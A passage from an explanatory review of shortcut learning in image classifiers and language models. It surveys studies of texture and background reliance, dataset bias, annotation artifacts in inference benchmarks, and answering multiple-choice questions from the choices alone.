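Interventions can also mislead, because they may create activations that no real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small network in which shifting the activations from one class towards another switches on a unit that is inactive for every natural input, and this unit changes the answer. Bringing the shifted activations back within the range of natural ones removes the effect. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an intervention can transfer the difference between two classes into a direction that natural activations hardly use but that still controls the output.

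A slant intervention therefore needs a comparison with real sheared images. If shifting the activations changes many answers but shearing the digits by the corresponding amount changes few, the intervention has probably activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Mu and Gilmer's mild shear hardly affected one convolutional network, so a large effect from a mild shift in a similar network would be suspicious.

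The bilinear network gives more direct evidence that it uses stroke orientation, because its formula connects the image to the scores without a probe. Pearce and colleagues looked for patterns that affect several digits' scores at once. The most important one separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a prominent horizontal line, chiefly 5. The second depended on the orientation of the top stroke. The network misclassified one test image of a 2, which had an unusually straight top and a steep diagonal, as a 7. Those strokes matched the main eigenvector for 7 better than the ones for 2, which respond to more curved and slanted strokes. The network's answers therefore depend on stroke orientation at particular positions. But a person might make the same mistake, so the error alone doesn't show that orientation is a shortcut.

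## Shortcuts in photograph collections

Photographs vary in far more ways than MNIST digits. ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, showing objects at many sizes and against many backgrounds, so a rule based on the brightness of one pixel would be nearly useless. But photographs also have regularities. People usually hold cameras level, so vertical and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones, and aeroplanes often appear against the sky.

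### Orientation tuning after training on tilted photographs

People and many animals judge small differences in angle best near vertical and horizontal. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested whether a network would develop the same bias from photographs alone. A network's square pixels and filters could also favour those two directions, even before training. They made three copies of ImageNet, rotating every photograph by 0 degrees in the first, 22.5 in the second and 45 in the third, and trained four VGG16 networks on each copy. The bias should rotate with the photographs if they caused it, but stay at vertical and horizontal in all twelve networks if the pixel grid did.

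Henderson and Serences faded each photograph to grey outside a circle, which removed the straight edges of the frame. They also left out the usual random mirror flips, which would have turned a tilt to one side into a tilt to the other. To test the networks, they filtered other photographs so that each contained edges close to a single orientation, with 48 images for each of 180 orientations. For every unit they computed the Fisher information,

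FI(θ) = f′(θ)² / v(θ),

where f(θ) is the unit's average response to orientation θ, f′(θ) is how fast that response changes with the angle, and v(θ) is how much it varies between images of the same orientation. Suppose a unit's average response rises from 2.0 to 2.4 over 4 degrees, with a variance of 0.05. The slope is 0.1 per degree and the Fisher information is 0.2. An unbiased estimate of the angle from this unit alone would typically be off by at least 1/√0.2, or about 2.2 degrees.

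In networks trained on upright photographs, the total information about orientation across a layer's units was highest near vertical and horizontal, as expected. In networks trained on tilted photographs, the peaks shifted by the angle of the tilt. More units preferred the common orientations, and those units responded to a narrower range of angles. Networks with random weights had only a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal, less than a fifth as strong in the deepest layer as in a standard trained VGG16, so the pixel grid explains little of the effect.

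This is stronger evidence about cause than the circle of edge filters in MNIST networks, because Henderson and Serences changed the training images and the units' preferred orientations changed with them. The bias was small or absent in the first few layers, though that may be due to the test images. When tested with fine stripes instead of filtered photographs, many first-layer units also preferred vertical or horizontal orientations.

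The tuning comes from the training data, but the experiment does not show that it is a shortcut. All 1,000 categories had the same tilt, so the tilt could not predict the label. Henderson and Serences also did not test whether the networks' answers depended on the extra units for common orientations. They found that the bias appeared within the first 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy levelled off. This is consistent with the bias helping classification, but they point out that the bias and the rise in accuracy could also both result from the network adapting to its images. Testing for a shortcut would require tilting some categories and not others during training, then reversing the tilts in the test.

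### Texture against shape

An elephant is recognisable from either its wrinkled skin or its outline, and most photographs show both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The objects and textures came from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the study had recognised the original images.

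Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these cases. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, chose the texture in 77.9 per cent. The other three networks chose the texture in 57.1 to 82.8 per cent.

They also showed that a network can classify many ImageNet photographs from very small patches. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that combines evidence from separate patches without using long-range relations between them. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0 per cent of photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full network. The researchers then replaced the texture of every training photograph with the style of a random painting and trained both networks on the results. On new images altered in the same way, the BagNet scored 10.0 per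 cent and the full network 79.0 per cent. The full network also chose the shape in 81 per cent of conflict images, up from 22 per cent, so its earlier preference for texture came largely from the training photographs rather than its design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the widely accepted view that such networks are biased towards texture. They weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting two cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each change as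 a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

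Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while disrupting local shape lowered it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape, and that better training makes it less dependent on any one cue.

The two experiments can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and texture contributes 3 points while shape contributes 2. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network always chooses "elephant". If we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and every other category has none, so the network always chooses correctly. A conflict test would find a texture bias of 100 per cent, and a suppression test would find that the network doesn't need texture. Both results would be correct,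 because the conflict test shows which cue has more influence when the two indicate different categories, while the suppression test shows whether the remaining cues are enough.

The results also depend on how much of each cue an image contains. Style transfer applies the new texture to the background as well as the object, which Burgert and colleagues consider unfair to shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the background's effect by making it white in the conflict images and then gradually restoring its texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose roughly linearly as the background returned, so the 77.9 per cent figure depends partly on the test images.

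The suppression test has a similar weakness. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. The network may have lost more accuracy from shuffling partly because shuffling removed more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network that has never seen them. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

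*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both designs. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. This matters for the conflict images, because convolutional networks choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels recognised the shape in only 4 per cent of them and the texture in 21 per cent.

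Kim and colleagues made clearer images from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. They scored each image by 1/r, where r is the position of the right label in the network's ranking, and divided the average texture score by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. ResNet-50's ratio was 0.49, which indicates almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But this test compares shape in some categories with texture in others, so a different choice of categories could change the result. It also measures how well a network recognizes objects from each cue, which doesn't necessarily predict its answer when the cues conflict.

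Networks therefore use texture along with other cues. The experiments agree more closely that networks with basic training depend more than people do on small regions of the image, whether those regions contain texture or local shape. The cues a network uses also depend on its training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it usually depended more on colour, and on aerial and satellite images it depended more on texture. Texture may well be the core feature of a ploughed field, in which case relying on it there wouldn't be a shortcut.

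### Backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to judge, because a truck on a beach is still a truck. *Noise or Signal* (2020), by Kai Xiao and three colleagues, measured how much networks depend on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The new backgrounds came from other photographs of the same class in one set and from photographs of random classes in another. Accuracy was lower with random backgrounds. Pasting can leave visible traces, but both sets contain them, so the difference reflects the backgrounds. Networks could also classify photographs from the background alone.

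A similar effect occurs in unedited wildlife photographs. Biologists leave camera traps, which take a picture when something moves, at fixed places in the wild. Every picture from one camera has nearly the same background, so if deer pass one camera and coyotes another, the background predicts the species. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used images from twenty such cameras and found that systems trained at some locations did poorly at others, especially at naming the species. Lighting also differed between locations, so backgrounds alone may not explain the failure. Researchers still use these images to test whether models work in new regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

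Two studies from November 2026 measured how much current classifiers depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used software to fill the gaps. Six representative models still gave the right label for 13.3 per cent of the empty scenes on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 labels. Across all 35 models tested, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. Keeping the objects and removing the scenes lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

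Bersch and colleagues then pasted other objects into the empty scenes. They ranked the objects by how far their category was from the category of the object they had removed. A classifier's last layer has a vector of weights uᵢ for each category i, and they defined the distance between two categories as

1 − uᵢ·uⱼ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Accuracy fell as the distance grew in every one of the 35 models, by 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest categories. These distances reflect what classifiers have learned about similarity, which may differ from what people find odd. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve. The trend was also an average over scenes. Nature scenes mostly followed it, but in some scenes, more often man-made ones, accuracy rose with distance.

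Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether different networks have trouble with the same backgrounds. Li cut eight kinds of animals and vehicles out of photographs and assigned each kind one of eight backgrounds, such as sky, grass or sea. Li used twenty ImageNet classifiers to find the assignment with the lowest accuracy, which put aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On new photographs, other classifiers got 43.7 per cent right with this assignment and 50.3 per cent with random ones. These figures cover only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by at most eight in 800 when Li pasted each object back into its own photograph, which was a check for effects of the pasting itself.

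The classifiers that did worst on ImageNet generally lost the most accuracy, so better classifiers seem to depend less on these backgrounds. The overall drop came mainly from a few combinations. When aeroplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea were left out, the hardest assignment lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

Li's results for aeroplanes help to explain why a background makes an object harder to recognise. The first twenty classifiers scored 4 to 6 points lower on aeroplanes against clouds or sky than on aeroplanes against plain grey, 30 points lower with snow, 37 with the sea and 51 with buildings. Buildings aren't unusual behind aeroplanes, since they appear in 37 per cent of the aeroplane photographs in the collection Li used, but they contain many edges that could hide an aeroplane's outline. Snow and sea are often about as smooth as sky, so the much larger losses with them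 suggest that the kind of scene matters too, perhaps because it counts as evidence for a different label.

For some categories, a network may be able to detect an object from its surroundings alone. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that several networks still detected a basketball in the background after the researchers had covered the ball, apparently because of the players and the court. They also detected bearskin hats from military uniforms. But covering an object can itself mislead a network. After software had removed a garden spider from a photograph of its web, adding the covering patch made the network detect a garden spider in the web.

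A collection can also avoid shortcuts. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a collection of 3.1 million images, checked one of its tasks, on almonds, by removing either the objects or the background. Networks did as well with a uniform blue background as with the original one, but scored only about 14 per cent when the objects were missing. A network trained on the backgrounds alone also did poorly, so the backgrounds contained no useful cue. This is due more to how the photographs were taken than to the size of the collection.

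### Where a shortcut forms in the network

A network that follows the background may still have detected the object. Bersch and colleagues examined this in a vision transformer by reading a separate label from each patch of the image. In some of the network's errors, many patches had the correct label. That label was among the network's top five guesses for the whole image in 98.7 per cent of these cases. The researchers wrote a rule that replaced the top guess with the second if the two had similar scores and the patches labelled with the second formed a compact group. This raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on 75,000 pasted images. The researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images, so the gain on new ones might be smaller. Most of the accuracy lost with distance came from other errors, in which few patches had the correct label.

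Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, traced planted cues through a network by exchanging parts between two copies of it. They trained one copy on clean images, in which the cue did not predict the label, and the other on images in which it nearly always did. One cue was an MNIST digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different digit for each class. Another was the background behind pasted birds. The third was gender, which was linked to hair colour in photographs of faces where the task was to recognise blond hair.

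Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks of layers and measured two effects. To measure the first, they combined early blocks trained on clean images with later blocks trained on images with the cue. If this reduces the error on clean test images, the early blocks of the original shortcut network must have contributed to the error by encoding the spurious feature. To measure the second, which they call forgetting, they combined early blocks trained on images with the cue with later blocks trained on clean images. Any extra error that remains shows how much useful information about the core feature the early blocks had lost. They trained the combined networks side by side with the originals, so that every block received the same number of updates.

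The table shows how much each block of ResNet-18 added to the two effects, as a percentage of the total error the cue caused. The sixth block is the final layer.

| Planted cue | Effect | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in corner | Encoding | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Digit in corner | Forgetting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
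| Background | Encoding | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Background | Forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Gender | Encoding | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Gender | Forgetting | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

ResNet-18 encoded the corner digit mostly in its third and fourth blocks and gender mostly in its fifth, but with all three cues it lost the core feature mainly in the final layer. After training with the digit in the corner, it misclassified 25.3 per cent of clean test images, compared with 4.3 per cent after clean training. The first five blocks account for 24 per cent of this 21-point increase. If only the final layer had been trained on clean images, about 5 points of the increase would have remained, for an error of about 9 per cent.

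"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading term here, because a final layer trained on clean images could recover most of the accuracy. The earlier blocks must therefore still have carried most of the information about the object, but the shortcut network's final layer gave that information too little weight. Similarly, the networks in Wang, He and Cui's MNIST experiment that relied on a bright marker could still tell the digits apart.

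No single block was responsible for the shortcut, and the pattern varied between networks and cues. A small vision transformer encoded the corner digit mostly in its second and third blocks, while all four networks encoded gender mainly in the fifth. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that retraining or freezing the same layers would work in every case. Their cues matched the label in nearly every training image, and a less reliable natural cue might affect the layers differently.

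### Source tags and frequencies

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on texture or backgrounds only if they already suspect those cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for unexpected cues. For each photograph, they computed a map of how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, a pixel's contribution is its value times its weight. For models with several layers, they passed the score backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that had produced it. They then clustered the maps so that a person could inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images.

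One classifier recognised many horses by a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a widely used benchmark. Because it was always near the edge of the image, the maps for these photographs looked alike and formed their own cluster. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a car, it labelled the car a horse. The classifier was an older type, not a deep network. The benchmark's ordinary test had not revealed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

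The method works best for cues that stay in one place, and may not produce a distinctive map for a cue spread over the whole image, such as a frequency. Any greyscale image can be written as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spacing and direction. Widely spaced stripes (low frequencies) carry the broad layout, and narrow ones (high frequencies) carry fine detail. If a few of these patterns are unusually strong in one category, a network can recognise the category from them alone.

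Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn in Image Classification?*, searched for frequency shortcuts by finding the frequencies that mattered most for each class and testing networks on images that contained only those. For some classes, the networks could recognize images from a small set of frequencies alone. These could be low or high frequencies and could correspond to shape or texture, depending on what separated the classes most easily. This agrees with theories of simplicity bias, but it suggests that texture and shape are less useful categories for describing what networks learn.

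Larger networks and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, did not fully remove these shortcuts. Augmentation helps only if it disturbs the frequencies a network relies on. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also found that some frequency shortcuts still worked on images from other sources, so testing on those images would not expose these shortcuts.

### Telling photograph collections apart

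Photograph collections may contain many regularities that go unnoticed. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve collections a photograph came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. Many of the collections were small and had obvious patterns, such as showing cars mostly from the side.

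Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three very large web collections whose makers had aimed for variety. A modern network identified the correct collection for 84.7 per cent of new photographs, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People found the task hard. To check whether the network had merely memorised its training images, Liu and He divided a single collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell them apart. It did no better than guessing on new photographs from that collection. The three original collections must therefore differ in ways that also hold for new photographs.

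The experiment doesn't identify how the collections differ. Accuracy stayed far above chance when Liu and He blurred the photographs or added noise, so traces of image compression can't be the whole explanation. The network's features were also somewhat useful for recognising objects, which suggests the collections differ partly in what they show. Some of the differences may be reasonable, for instance if one collection contains more product photographs.

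A network's ability to tell collections apart can become a shortcut for recognising objects only if the collection also predicts the label. Suppose a dataset combines two collections, with 90 per cent of the dogs coming from the first and 90 per cent of the cats from the second, and a network can identify the collection 85 per cent of the time. If it labelled every photograph that seemed to come from the first collection a dog and every other photograph a cat, it would be right in 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78 per cent of cases, without using any information about the animal. If each collection supplied half of the dogs and half of the cats, the same rule would be right only 50 per cent of the time, even though the collections would be just as easy to tell apart.

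## Shortcuts in text benchmarks and large pretrained models

Shortcuts also occur in text, where the cue is usually a word or a pattern of words. The best-studied case is natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as entailment if it must be true given the premise, neutral if it may be true, or contradiction if it is false. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is contradiction.

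Researchers built the two main collections by paying crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. The premises in SNLI are photo captions, while those in MultiNLI (MNLI) come from several genres of writing.

### Guessing the label from half of each item

Nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test items correctly and 53.9 per cent of MNLI's. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent.

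The classifier succeeded because workers used a few quick methods for each label. For an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, and for a contradiction, they used a negative word such as "nobody" or "never". The sentences about dogs above are the example from SNLI's instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example primed the workers. "Animals" and "outdoors" both became signs of entailment.

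Some cues were reliable but rare. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of the entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. If the three labels are equally common, labelling every such hypothesis as entailed is right about 96 per cent of the time, but this covers only 3 per cent of the items. The classifier's score came from combining many cues like this one.

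MNIST's preprocessing gave every digit the same position regardless of its label, which made ink at certain pixels predictive. The instructions for SNLI linked cues to labels more directly, because workers used different methods for different labels. This was more like the printer's error that put all the sevens on yellow paper. More workers following the same instructions would probably have produced the same cues, just as more digits from the same clerk would have had the same position. In both datasets, the test items came from the same procedure as the training items, so using the shortcut raised scores on the ordinary test.

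Haste alone can't explain the cues, because language models produce them too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on SNLI's hypotheses alone. BERT then correctly labelled 72 per cent of SNLI's items and 88 per cent of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 may have learned SNLI's style from the web, or the task may lead people and models to use the same few methods.

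Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences got 87.6 per cent of MNLI's easy items right but only 64.1 per cent of the hard ones. This suggests that the model used the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier, although the easy items may also be easier to understand. Keeping only the hard items wouldn't solve the problem. If we drop every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears only in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them.

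### Word overlap and the HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a conflict test for one cue, the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a system can get this right by assuming that a premise entails every hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. The same assumption gives the wrong answer for that hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

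Training on MNLI did little to discourage this rule. The training set contained 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them with a second simple rule. The remaining 128 were few enough for a large network to memorise.

The test, called HANS, has 30,000 pairs of sentences made from templates. In half of them the premise entails the hypothesis, and in the other half it doesn't, although the words overlap just as much. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MNLI, then tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right on the first half. On the second half they mostly scored below 10 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called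 the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Scores this far below chance show that something misled the models. But every pair in HANS has high overlap, so a general tendency to answer "entailment" for odd, template-made sentences would produce the same scores as reliance on overlap. Testing low-overlap pairs from similar templates would have distinguished the two explanations. Other work had found that BERT could handle grammar that requires telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues largely blame the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the failures.

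### Inference tests on later language models

Larger models have mostly overcome these two failures. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on five inference benchmarks, including HANS, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The largest models scored well above 70 per cent on all but one benchmark. On HANS, a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50 per cent, so a score above 70 per cent requires correct answers on more than 40 per cent of the misleading half.

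The exception was ANLI, whose makers asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced it, reported that on the last two of the dataset's three rounds, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did little better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone. None of the models Madaan and colleagues tested passed 70 per cent on the third round. In 2026, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2 per cent over all three rounds, and Grok 4.7 scored 77.9 per cent on a smaller sample.

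Those two figures come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026). *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested eight language models and repeated the split into easy and hard MNLI items with a similar hypothesis-only classifier. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, correctly answered 93.6 per cent of the easy items and 87.4 per cent of the hard ones. Its gap of about 6 percentage points compares with 23.5 for the best model in 2018.

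The cues are still in the benchmark, though, and models can still use them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from the items and measured

R = 100 × (altered accuracy − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance).

A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI had an R of 72, meaning its accuracy fell only from 87.8 to about 73 per cent with every noun missing. The seven language models that answered without first reasoning in text kept 36 to 70 per cent of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons first, kept 43 per cent on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI.

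The models might have recognised MNLI items that they had seen in training. To rule this out, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives R for six of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered cue-free items (%) | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
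|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

All the models did better on the MNLI-style items when nouns were removed, which leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place. The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes those words. This is good evidence that the models were using the cues, because a general difference in difficulty would not change direction. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, including that the cue-free hypotheses are longer, and most items had only one human checker.

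This is a suppression test, like Burgert and colleagues' experiments with photographs, so it doesn't show that the models follow the cues when the sentences are intact. The models' accuracy of 93 to 98 per cent on unaltered cue-free items shows that they can do the task without the best-known cues. A conflict test, for example with entailed hypotheses that contain "never", could show whether they follow the cues in intact sentences.

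### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice questions allow a similar test, in which a model sees the answer choices but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the choices alone and tested it on new items. The last column of the table gives the model's score on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

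| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Choices only (%) | Share of the distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (with images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |

Attempts to repair a benchmark sometimes made it worse. MMLU-Pro added wrong answers written by a language model to MMLU's questions, which lowered the score from guessing but gave the wrong answers a recognisable style. TruthfulQA cut its wrong answers to one per question after other researchers had shown that picking the odd one out worked well, yet the new version is the easiest in the table to solve from the choices alone. GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag, was harder than HellaSwag to answer from the choices alone without special training, but after training the small model scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag and 87 per cent on HellaSwag.

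These figures describe the benchmarks, since this model was trained to answer from the choices alone. Without that training, the same model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the choices. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that also sees the question need not use such cues.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the answer choices without the questions, and without training them for this task. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four choices. Letting the models reason first improved their accuracy in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw the complete questions, but in only 15 when they saw just the choices.

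The researchers then read 180 of the written explanations that three models gave for their ARC answers. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected choices that were false in themselves or guessed the missing question. These guesses matched the real question 83 per cent of the time when the model chose the right answer and 9 per cent when it chose a wrong one. Working out a question from its possible answers takes some knowledge of science, so it is hard to call this a shortcut in the same sense as counting negations. Written explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these passed three standard checks, including one in which the models mentioned cues the researchers had planted.

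One item did contain a plain shortcut. The question was which object could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

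*BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for finding flawed questions, supports this distinction. Models did much better on questions they could also answer from the choices alone. But they did slightly worse on questions the tool marked as containing shortcuts than on the rest. A model can answer from the choices alone because the question is easy, so doing so doesn't prove that the question is flawed.

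### Image-and-text models and unusual backgrounds

CLIP models learn from pictures and captions collected on the web. To classify a photograph, they compare it with a short caption for each category and choose the closest match. Earlier tests suggested that they relied less on spurious features than networks trained on ImageNet did. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had usually designed those tests around the mistakes of ImageNet networks, and that CLIP may make different ones.

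Wang, Lin and colleagues' own test, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an application for recording wildlife, according to *SwordBench* (2026). One group of photographs shows each animal against a common background, and the other shows it against a less common one. A CLIP model trained on 400 million web images recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent of those on grass. According to the project's page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, networks trained on ImageNet were more robust on these photographs than CLIP. The researchers also found that larger models and better training data reduced CLIP's drop in accuracy.

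Two later studies question whether backgrounds cause the losses. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the photographs to the animal. The gaps between the groups, about 10 and 6 percentage points for two large CLIP models, hardly changed. Something else must make the second group harder, perhaps the animals' poses.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, blocked one region of each photograph at a time and measured how much this weakened CLIP's match with the caption it had chosen. They attributed a mistake to the background if the most important regions lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the common group and 46.6 per cent of the other group, but they attributed only 6.2 and 7.3 per cent of these mistakes to backgrounds, so backgrounds explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage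 points between the two error rates. Most of the other mistakes confused similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. The method may miss cases where the background only decides between two such animals.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that CounterAnimal's photographs were divided according to CLIP's accuracy. This may explain why ImageNet networks seemed more robust, since a test built around one model's mistakes will tend to favour other models. Wang, Lin and colleagues had made the same objection to earlier tests, which were built around ImageNet networks' mistakes and so tended to favour CLIP. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a test for models that answer questions about images, built from GPT-4o's mistakes, so comparisons between GPT-4o and other models on it have the same weakness.

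Agarwal and colleagues controlled the background directly by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories against twenty backgrounds each. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with losses ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. Editing can also change the object or leave visible traces, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the losses are large enough to suggest that web-scale training has not removed the model's reliance on backgrounds.

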